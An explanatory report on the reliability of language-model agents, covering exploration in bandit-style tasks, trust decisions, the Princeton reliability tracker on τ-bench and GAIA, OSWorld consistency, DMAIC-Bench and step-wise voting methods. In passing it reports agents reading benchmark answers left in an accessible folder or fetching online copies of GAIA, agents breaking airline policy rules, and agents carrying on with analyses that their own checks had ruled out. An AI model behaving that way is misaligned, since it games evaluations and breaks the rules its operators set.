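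The models that re-tested too much had run out of new candidates worth trying. In the real-protein test, DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 2.4 different proteins per search. When Karim and Keon gave DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of ten untried candidates each round, the value of their final choices rose by more than three. A summary of past readings, which had been essential for GPT-4, hardly changed how much the models re-tested.

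More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still used most of their measurements for re-tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round, but it measured its final choice only once in 78% of searches on the generated proteins. Poor exploration has therefore persisted in models from 2026, but the remedy depends on the model, because a list of new candidates doesn't help a model that relies on single measurements.

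#### The effect of names

An algorithm like UCB ignores the names of its options, but a language model has learned associations with almost every word. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three options that always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best. UCB's regret was 15% of the largest possible loss, and so was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's when the options had random codes for names.

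In a version about recommending clothes, the openly available Qwen3-32B lost 1% when the options' labels, "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", matched their rewards. It lost 90% when Austin and colleagues swapped the first and last labels. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 22% with the same swap, but 56% when the names described clothes and the most suitable-sounding ones had the lowest rewards. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but an effect as large as Qwen's is unlikely to be due to chance.

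Warning the agent in the prompt that option names might mislead usually reduced regret when the names were misleading, but increased it when they weren't. Real names are often informative, and an agent that ignores them loses one of the main advantages of using a language model. But an agent that prefers "priority refund" to "standard refund" whatever the results is relying too much on the name. The airline can check for this bias by renaming the options in a test and seeing whether the agent's choices change.

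### What retraining adds

Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison of prompting with fine-tuning came up earlier, used a problem in which an agent has an energy level from 0 to 9. Working earns the agent a ninth of a point per unit of energy and may use up one unit. Charging loses the agent 0.02 points and may add one unit. The probability p that the level changes differs between tasks.

A computer finds the best policy by backward induction. At the last step, charging is pointless, so the agent should work. At the step before, the computer compares working twice with charging and then working. With one unit of energy and p = 0.8, working twice earns 0.13 points on average and charging first earns 0.18, so the agent should charge. With two units, it should work. Repeating the calculation back to the first step gives the best action in every situation.

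The prompt contained two examples of optimal play from the same task. The table shows how much of the best possible reward each policy lost.

| Steps | Random choices | Examples in context only | Fine-tuned, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 16% | 3% |
| 10 | 50% | 31% | 15% |
| 15 | 46% | 43% | 15% |

With five steps, the examples alone prevented most of the loss, but with 15, the model without fine-tuning did little better than chance. This was a weak form of in-context use, though, because the model was Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, released in 2023, and it could output only an action, without reasoning first. Fine-tuning also required 3,200 practice tasks with the optimal actions already worked out.

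The examples in the prompt still mattered after fine-tuning. When they showed random play instead of optimal play, the fine-tuned model lost about 20% on five-step tasks, slightly more than the original model lost with examples of optimal play.

Schmied and colleagues also retrained Gemma 2. After fine-tuning on 32,000 demonstrations of UCB, the model had about as little regret as UCB. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts helped less. It raised the share of options the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points, but that model still explored worse than UCB. Karim and Keon trained a small program from scratch on generated proteins. On new generated proteins, it chose better than all five language models but only as well as Karim and Keon's simple rule. On real protein data, it did worse than the best rule.

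Retraining clearly helps a weak model on a narrow kind of problem whose best actions are already known, but none of these experiments tested a strong reasoning model with and without fine-tuning.

### Relying on an imperfect partner

A refund agent may also have to decide whether to trust another system's work, check it or do the work itself. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) turns such choices into 324 scenarios of three decisions each, with every probability and cost stated in the prompt. Chu and Huang found the best decisions by using a computer to work through every possible sequence of actions and results.

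In one scenario, the agent must complete two jobs of type X, with a job of type Y in between. It can give each job to a partner or pay for a backup that always succeeds. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X. If it is good, it succeeds at X 90% of the time; if not, 30% of the time. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's skill at X to good or bad with equal probability. A failure on the last job costs 12, and the backup for it costs 3.5.

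If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. The possible reset lowers this to 72.5%, so the partner would complete the last job 73.5% of the time. The expected cost of relying on the partner is then 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the cost of the backup. If the partner fails at the first job, the expected cost of relying on it rises to 5.88, and the agent should pay for the backup. The result of the Y job doesn't affect this choice, because skill at Y is independent of skill at X.

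Chu and Huang ran seven models once on each scenario, without tools. The table also counts two kinds of mistake in the first decision.

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Needless tests, of 32 | Short-sighted choices, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 14 |
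| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 8 |

The models bought 108 needless tests, which are paid checks of a partner's reliability that cost more than they are worth. Of these, 61 could not have reduced later costs. A refund agent makes the same mistake if it asks a customer for a document that would not affect its decision.

A short-sighted choice saves a little now but gives up information that would be worth more later. In one scenario, the agent can book the route suggested by one adviser or the routes suggested by two advisers at once. Booking both costs 0.02 less at first, but the agent learns only whether at least one route worked. It can't tell which adviser to trust next time, and the total expected cost is 0.60 higher. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 each booked both routes.

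How a scenario presented the information also mattered. In each of seven matched pairs, the agent could learn about a partner by giving it work in one scenario and by paying for an audit in the other. Sonnet 5 made the best first choice in none of the seven work scenarios and all seven audit scenarios. A tester who looked only at the audit scenarios would have concluded that Sonnet 5 valued information correctly.

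The number of wrong decisions doesn't measure their severity. Gemini 3.8 Flash made fewer wrong decisions than GPT-6 Luna (66 against 88), but its average regret was slightly higher, so its mistakes were worse on average.

Chu and Huang also tested whether models chose badly because they had misjudged the partner. In 24 scenarios, they added the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states to the prompt. Luna then corrected four of its earlier mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku 4.5 corrected six but made five new ones. Having these probabilities was therefore not enough for the models to choose well, which resembles the knowing-doing gap in Gemma 2. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since each model answered only once under each condition.

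Chu and Huang also ran each scenario only once, so their results don't show whether Sol would fail the same ten again. Sol's average accuracy per decision was 99.0%. At that rate, the compounding formula gives a 97% chance of getting all three decisions right, which is almost exactly what they observed.

### From small problems to real tasks

A failure on a small problem is informative because it has few possible explanations. The prompt is short, the agent has all the information it needs, and the right answer is indisputable. If a model pays for useless checks when the prompt states their exact cost and reliability, an airline has reason to watch for the same behavior in its refund agent.

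Success in these experiments is weaker evidence about real work. Sol did almost perfectly when it knew every probability, but a refund agent doesn't know the chance that a particular caller is an impostor. GPT-6.1 Sol, a later model, did worse than a simple rule on the generated proteins, where it had to discover what was valuable. Feedback at a refund desk is also slower and less complete than in the experiments. The airline may learn of a fraudulent claim only months later, and a customer whose valid claim the agent refused may never complain.

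The experiments may also make deployed agents look worse than they are. Karim and Keon, like Chu and Huang, gave their models no tools because they wanted to measure the models' own choices. In practice, an agent that knows the UCB algorithm but doesn't follow it could run it as a program and use the result. The airline could even let ordinary software choose between emails and texts. It would need software to count the replies anyway, since the agent doesn't remember earlier customers.

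This limits how much any such experiment can show about real tasks. If someone can write a problem down precisely enough to compute the best policy, the airline can often use ordinary software instead of a language model. The model is useful for choices that are hard to formalise, such as whether an odd detail in a claim justifies another question, and the experiments give only indirect evidence about those choices.

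The airline can narrow the gap by building small problems from its own work. It could simulate claims with a chosen fraud rate and cost per document check, calculate when a check is worthwhile, and withhold some of those figures from the agent. If the agent buys needless checks on the same kind of claim in every run, the airline can add a rule for that kind of claim to the scaffold.

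## What repeated runs of current agents show

On realistic tasks nobody can calculate the best policy, so testers assess an agent's reliability by running it repeatedly on the same tasks. In the broadest such experiment, Rabanser and colleagues applied their twelve metrics to 15 models. They keep the scores on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website run from Princeton. Two other groups have since run agents repeatedly on desktop software and on industrial data analysis, and their results help show which findings depend on the choice of task.

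### The Princeton experiment

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Each attempted two benchmarks.

τ-bench, the source of the airline policy in the refund example, tests whether an agent follows procedure. Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 airline tasks whose answer keys had survived checking.

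GAIA tests open-ended research. Each of its 165 questions has one short correct answer, and finding it may require browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet or running code. The easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. People typically get over 90% right.

The protocol calls for five runs of each task under normal conditions, followed by the three robustness tests. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so the agents may look more consistent than they are at the settings people use.

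They also used only one scaffold per benchmark, so a fault in a scaffold can look like a weakness in a model. While preparing the final results, the team found that its GAIA scaffold failed every question with an Excel file because a software import was missing. The scaffold also left the correct answers in a folder the agents could open, and many agents went directly to online copies of the benchmark. The final version fixes the import, removes the answers and blocks the common copies.

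### How much reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy. On the tracker, overall reliability is 0.69 for the least accurate agent, which succeeds in 16.7% of runs, and 0.85 for the most accurate, which succeeds in 80.0%.

These figures exaggerate how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because an agent that fails five times in six still gets more than two thirds of the available reliability points. The most accurate agent closes 76% of the gap to a perfect accuracy score and 52% of the gap to a perfect reliability score, so reliability has improved, but more slowly than accuracy.

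The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to τ-bench's more structured tasks. Google's smaller models are an exception on GAIA. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.84 for reliability, up from 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash 13 months earlier, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's provider page for Google.

#### Consistency

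Comparing two OpenAI models on the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), gives the clearest view of recent progress. The published percentages fit three runs per task rather than five. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. With three runs, a task scores 1 for outcome consistency if all the results agree and 1/9 if they don't, so the number of tasks with mixed results can be calculated from the average score. The table combines this calculation with scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

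| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 12 or 13 of 26 | 18 or 19 of 26 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 6 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in every run on about six more tasks than the older model, which matters a great deal to an airline. The number of tasks with mixed results fell only from six to five, a difference that chance could easily produce. The newer model consistently solved tasks that the older one had consistently failed, but it was not noticeably less erratic. Almost two thirds of its gain in overall reliability came from predictability.

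GPT-5.5 was much less steady on GAIA, where its outcome consistency was only 0.60, compared with 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its use of resources also varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench, with resource scores of 0.61 and 0.84 respectively. A score of 0.61 means that the spread in cost, time and calls between runs was typically about half the average.

Older pages on the same site use the faulty consistency formula mentioned earlier, which gives zero to every task with mixed results. An agent's score on those pages is therefore the share of tasks on which all its runs agreed. For the 13 agents in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, that share ranged from 31% to 77%.

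Rabanser and colleagues also report that agents choose similar kinds of action in each run but vary the order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for consistency in the proportions of its actions and 0.53 for consistency in their sequence. Part of this difference comes from the metrics, because two runs with the same sequence must also have the same proportions, but the reverse is not true. The scores therefore give only weak support to the researchers' view that agents have a particular problem with planning.

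Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can attempt a task in more ways, so its runs can vary more. On the harder GAIA questions, Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions, and most models' costs became harder to predict.

#### Robustness

Agents coped well with simulated tool faults. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's GAIA page, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy, but the test was easy because automatic retries hid most of the faults from the agent. Reformatting the data also did little harm, and no agent lost more than 9% of its accuracy on GAIA.

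Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more. The median agent kept 82% of its accuracy on GAIA, and the worst kept 66%. Even the agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77%, so its success rate fell from 68.5% to about 53%. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on τ-bench and 9% on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline request leads to a small set of valid actions however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a research question can start a completely different web search.

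GPT-4o's rewordings were not always equivalent to the originals, though. In one published example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The casual version is about the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Other rewordings may have lost details that the agent needed, and GAIA accepts only answers that match the expected text almost exactly. Some of the measured sensitivity could therefore come from GPT-4o's changes to the content of the questions.

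#### Predictability

Calibration has improved in newer models, and Rabanser and colleagues single out the Claude family. But calibration scores can rise without any change in how an agent judges its work. If an agent always reports nearly 100% confidence, its calibration score will be close to its success rate, so the score rises whenever the agent succeeds more often. Google's models show this pattern on the airline tasks.

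| | Success rate | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Random guessing gives a discrimination of 0.5, so Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence is almost no help in identifying which airline requests it got wrong. GPT-5.5 did improve on its predecessor in both respects. On GAIA, discrimination has stagnated or fallen. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.57.

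When Rabanser and colleagues set aside the airline tasks in which each agent was least confident, most agents were no more accurate on the remaining tasks than if random ones had been set aside. An airline would therefore have had little success using most of these agents' confidence to decide which cases to send to an employee. Unlike most models, which overestimated their results, Claude Opus 4.7 consistently underestimated its own on GAIA.

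#### Safety

Recent models break the airline's rules much less often than early ones. The weakest agent broke a rule in roughly two thirds of its runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 14%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 3%. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.5, did not improve on GPT-5.2, breaking a rule in 6% of its runs compared with 5%.

Not all of the remaining violations were minor. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity weight of 0.6. A medium violation has a weight of 0.5, so at least one must have been in the highest category.

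That category is also narrower than its name implies. The judge, GPT-4o, rates each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe scores from 6 to 8 as high severity and give exposed personal data as an example. But Rabanser and colleagues count scores up to 8 as medium when they convert the ratings into weights, so an agent that reveals a customer's personal details could get half the maximum penalty. The researchers list human checks of the judge's ratings as future work.

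### Whether accuracy makes the other measures redundant

These results are relevant to the objection that developers should just make models more capable and let reliability follow. Rabanser and colleagues compare this objection to fairness in machine learning, where a classifier that makes no mistakes can't make more of them about one group than another.

They accept the argument for perfect accuracy but consider it almost useless in practice. Researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, so agents will probably stay imperfect on the tasks that matter at the time, and an imperfect agent's accuracy alone doesn't show how it will fail.

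Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, which seems to support the objection. An airline that picked a model by accuracy alone would usually get one of the more reliable ones.

However, much of this correlation comes from how the overall score is built. Predictability makes up a third of the score, and an agent that is always confident gets a predictability score close to its accuracy. The correlation falls to about 0.55 if only consistency and robustness count, and to about 0.43 for outcome consistency alone.

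The consistency of individual agents supports the researchers' reply. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs could have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so agents at today's accuracy levels can differ widely in consistency. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 has a success rate of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60, while another agent has a success rate of 68.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.84. The difference in accuracy is far too small to explain the difference in consistency.

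When the team added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the two newest Gemini models, each was clearly more accurate than its predecessor. Their reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The tracker has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or later models, so it can't show whether the same holds for the strongest models now available. The researchers called their findings tentative in *New Paper*, an AI as Normal Technology post about an earlier version of the study.

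The objection is strongest where agents already succeed almost every time, and there the airline can do less testing. It is much weaker for tasks like GAIA's. A high overall reliability score also doesn't guarantee that an agent is useful for those tasks. An agent that answers only 25.7% of the questions correctly scores 0.82 for reliability, above GPT-5.5's 0.79, partly because it fails on the same questions every time.

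### Agents that operate a computer

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied why agents that operate desktop programs by clicking and typing are inconsistent. They used tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark covering office software, web browsers and operating systems. GPT-5, running in the Agent S3 scaffold, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

Their experiments changed one condition at a time and measured how many tasks each agent solved in all three of three runs.

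| | Original tasks | Cosmetic changes to the screen | Clearer instructions | Clearer instructions and a refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 42.4% |

Cosmetic changes, which had no bearing on the task, clearly hurt Claude. The fall for GPT-5 could be due to chance.

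Clearer instructions raised the figure for all three models. Some OSWorld tasks allow several reasonable readings, but the grading software accepts only one, so an agent that chooses a different reasonable reading each time looks unreliable. The researchers consulted the grading software when they rewrote the instructions, which a real user can't do. The gain is therefore an estimate of how much inconsistency came from a mismatch between the instructions and the grader.

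For the last column, a model used the successes and failures of earlier runs to write a plan for the agent to follow, then revised it after further runs. This helped GPT-5 the most. Kimi gained less, and Claude did slightly worse than with clearer instructions alone, possibly because it tends to solve tasks by writing code, whose effects are harder to see in the record of a run. The method also requires knowing which earlier runs really succeeded, so a refund desk would need employees to check past cases before using it.

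Removing randomness from the model did not eliminate inconsistency between runs. The researchers ran three smaller, openly available models at temperature zero and prevented server load from affecting the calculations. The share of tasks solved every time rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. For all three, this share was still lower than the average success rate. Small differences in how the computer responds can still change what the agent does, and an agent with no randomness may be worse at adapting to them.

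### Tasks in which the agent should stop

An agent can also fail by carrying on when it has found a reason to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 data analysis tasks based on quality control in factories. DMAIC is a standard procedure with the stages define, measure, analyse, improve and control. Each stage has conditions that must hold before the next one makes sense. For example, an engineer has to check the gauge before comparing parts. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the measurements, or can distinguish fewer than five categories, the comparison is worthless.

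The benchmark pairs versions of a task that differ only in their data. In one version the check succeeds and the agent should continue, and in the other the check fails and the agent should stop or switch to a different analysis. An agent that always continues or always stops therefore gets only one version of each pair right.

Across 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should not have. In 272 decisions, the agent did the check correctly and reported a result that ruled out the next analysis, but in 201 of them it went ahead anyway.

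Rerunning the agents did little to help because their errors were mostly systematic. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the best solved only 37% of the tasks at least once. The share of tasks solved all three times ranged from 10% to 29% across agents. On the 18 tasks that required switching to another analysis, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task in all three runs, and the other two solved at most two tasks each that way.

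The 19% depends on a strict rule, though. Software checks the record of each run and counts a forbidden calculation as a failure even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Certified quality experts therefore read a sample of the reports from 11 of the agents. They estimated that in 47% of reports the agent acted on invalid evidence when it should have stopped, with a 95% interval from 31% to 61%. On this sample, the difference between decisions to continue and decisions to stop was 73 percentage points under the software's rule and 25 points under the experts' judgment. In the refund example, the software would count the calculation itself as a failure, while the experts would count only the offer of money. The airline cares mainly about the money, but an agent that keeps calculating refunds it should not pay is still poorly suited to working unattended.

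When the prompt said that a justified stop counted as finishing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on decisions to stop but fell from 82% to 67% on decisions to continue. The other 12 models all stayed below 50% on decisions to stop. In a smaller follow-up, stating the rules themselves in the prompt raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on decisions to stop by 25 points, with almost no loss on decisions to continue. The same rules made Astra wrongly abandon far more valid analyses, which lowered its accuracy on decisions to continue by 42 points.

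Peng and colleagues also built 16 tasks from genetics, with a prompt that set out the protocol and the consequences of a failed check. Three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 62 of 72 decisions. When the prompt gave only the numerical thresholds, correct stops on first attempts fell from 20 of 24 to 17, and the entire drop came from one of the two kinds of genetic study. The genetics tasks also differed from the factory tasks in subject and in the software's restrictions, so the higher scores can't be attributed to the prompt's wording alone.

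### Where the studies agree and differ

An agent's average success rate overstates how many tasks it solves every time, by similar amounts on τ-bench and OSWorld. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Kimi 2.5, the share of tasks solved in all three runs was 6 to 15 percentage points below the average. If failures were spread randomly across tasks, the gap would be much larger. GPT-5 would have solved 19% of the OSWorld tasks in all three runs, instead of 45%. Most failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and an airline can identify many of those tasks in advance by rerunning its test cases. More runs will reveal more tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. Over ten runs, the share that GPT-5 solved every time fell to 36%.

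Some apparent disagreements come from differences in scoring. The Princeton results suggest that changes to an agent's environment have little effect, while the OSWorld results show that cosmetic changes clearly hurt Claude's performance. But Claude's average success rate on OSWorld fell only from 70.2% to 67.5%, which is a robustness of 0.96 by the Princeton formula, as good as most of the scores on the tracker. The harm is easier to see in the number of tasks solved every time, and an airline should track that number when it updates its booking software.

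The wording of instructions affected agents in all three studies, for more than one reason. Casual rewording lowered success on GAIA, while added detail raised it on OSWorld by showing the agent what the grader required. In the factory tasks, a sentence about when to stop changed the agent's choices in both directions. An airline should therefore repeat its tests after any change to the prompt, and include both requests the agent should grant and requests it should refuse.

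The contrast between GPT-5.5's 94% compliance on τ-bench and the 19% rate of correct stops on DMAIC-Bench is the hardest to interpret. The τ-bench prompt includes the airline's policy, while the DMAIC-Bench factory prompt doesn't state the professional standard the agent has to apply. τ-bench also counts every run without a violation as compliant, including runs in which the agent never had a reason to stop. To compare the two, a tester would have to measure how often the agent pays customers who are entitled to nothing under the policy.

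## Splitting a task among many calls or agents

When an agent handles a whole refund in one conversation, all its earlier work stays in its context, including any mistakes, which can lead to more mistakes. A scaffold can avoid this by sending each step to a separate model call that sees only what the step requires, or by giving parts of the task to agents with different roles.

### One call per step

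A call given only one step has a short context with no failed attempts. Its answer is also short, so the scaffold can run the same step several times and choose an answer by vote. Voting on whole trajectories is much harder, because two runs that both reach the right result rarely take exactly the same actions.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, presented MAKER, a system that splits a task as finely as possible. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In Apple's earlier experiments, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution failed on far smaller versions of the puzzle.

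For each move, MAKER sends the model the rules, a procedure to follow, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, for example by leaving out a disk. Each remaining reply counts as a vote, and two replies agree only if they match exactly. MAKER keeps asking until one answer leads every other by k votes, then passes the new position to the next call.

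Let p be the chance that a single vote is right. In the worst case, all the wrong votes are for the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

This is because each sequence of votes in which the right answer wins can be paired with one in which the wrong answer wins, by swapping the right and wrong votes. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every pair, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

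The chance of a perfect run is P raised to the number of steps, where P is the step accuracy. The example with 20 disks uses a step accuracy of 99%.

| Required lead, k | Wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 100 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger to be about as reliable. A lead of four takes only about 4.1 votes per step on average, or 4.3 million calls for the whole puzzle.

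This works only if the steps are small. If one call made 1,000 moves, each with 99% accuracy, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the scaffold would need a vast number of replies before the correct ones outnumbered the rest.

#### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues tried several models on random moves from the puzzle to estimate their error rates and costs. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. It got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, and its error rate did not rise noticeably with the number of disks, which supports keeping each call's context short. Without voting, it would have made about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. With a required lead of three votes, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

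MAKER then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A single successful run shows, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of success is above 5%. The record of votes is better evidence because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three votes, as the theory predicts.

Meyerson and colleagues published sample replies for one move that needed 18 votes. In some of them, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end. It thought disk 14 was on top when disk 2 was, and proposed putting disk 13 there. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when they drew more votes afterwards.

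Discarding suspicious replies mainly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Removing replies longer than about 700 tokens barely changed the average accuracy because, although roughly 10% of them were wrong, they were very rare. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. This happened on many more moves when software repaired malformed replies and let long ones through, so some errors tended to recur on the same move even in this very uniform task.

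### What voting cannot fix

MAKER's prompt included a plan for solving the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg clockwise, and the move in between is the only legal one that leaves that disk in place. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could do the same, but they chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a very long plan. A refund agent has no such plan to follow, because its next step depends on what the customer says.

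A model can sometimes work out the steps itself. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini split multiplications of five-digit and six-digit numbers into simpler problems, using votes to choose both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication is unusually easy to split, because the parts don't change while the model works on them.

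Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one. Suppose the refund agent picks the correct compensation rule 40% of the time and the same wrong rule 60% of the time. By the formula, the correct rule has a 23% chance of winning with a lead of three and less than 2% with a lead of ten, so voting is less reliable than a single call. If the wrong votes were split evenly among three rules, the correct rule would usually win with the same 40%.

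Average step accuracy doesn't show whether voting will help. An agent with a 1% chance of error on each step has an average step accuracy of 99%, and so does an agent that always fails on one step in a hundred and never on the rest. Voting makes the first agent almost perfect but doesn't help the second, because its errors are systematic.

The same applies to whole tasks with a short answer that software can compare. If voting continued until one answer led by three votes, an erratic agent's success rate would rise from 80% to 98%, while an all-or-nothing agent's would stay at 80%. Current agents are somewhere in between. In the Princeton experiment, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on only six of the 26 airline tasks, so voting could help only with those of the six that it usually got right.

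Voting also requires answers that can be compared. Two calls can agree on a disk move or on a refund of $412, but two replies to a customer will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could check whether two answers mean the same thing, though that model would also make errors. At a refund desk, the calls must vote on a proposed refund before the scaffold issues it, since three calls that each issued the refund would pay the customer three times.

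### Hard steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied step-by-step voting to a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of cells has n red pieces on the left, n blue pieces on the right and one empty cell between them. The goal is for the two colours to swap sides. Pieces can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one piece of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 pieces a side. As with MAKER, the prompt explained the strategy, and the models had no tools.

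In Checkers Jumping, calling the model once per move generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once or restarting from the current position whenever the model stopped. OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right almost every time but failed on a few of them more than half the time. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, its error rate was at most 8% on any single move.

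On these hard steps, the models usually chose the right move but wrote down the resulting position incorrectly. o4-mini tended to leave out one red piece in a long row of red pieces, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue piece. Models from different companies had trouble with largely different steps, so the puzzle alone does not explain the difficulty.

#### Looking a few moves ahead

A call given only the current position can't use information from neighboring moves, and later calls can't correct its mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé therefore give the model slightly more to do on steps where it seems unsure. Their method, LEAD, first asks for the next move in several separate calls. If all the answers agree, it accepts that move. If they don't, it asks the model for several sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and others from the one before. It discards any sequence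 that contradicts a move already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the remaining sequences.

A model's accuracy on a move can depend heavily on where its sequence starts. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when the sequence began with that move, 74% when it began one move earlier, and 100% when it began two moves earlier.

The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle. The voting method uses a lead of three.

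| Model and pieces per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

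With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 pieces a side but solved it only 20% of the time with 13, even though the smaller puzzle takes fewer steps. Success depended on whether the puzzle contained a step that the model usually got wrong, and more votes would not have corrected such a step.

Plain voting sometimes worked better than LEAD. Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, solved the 14-piece puzzle every time with plain voting but only 84% of the time with LEAD. Looking ahead also made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves. Most of LEAD's benefit came from combining sequences with different starting points. When Pushkin and Abbé used only sequences that began at the current position, o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces fell from 76% to zero.

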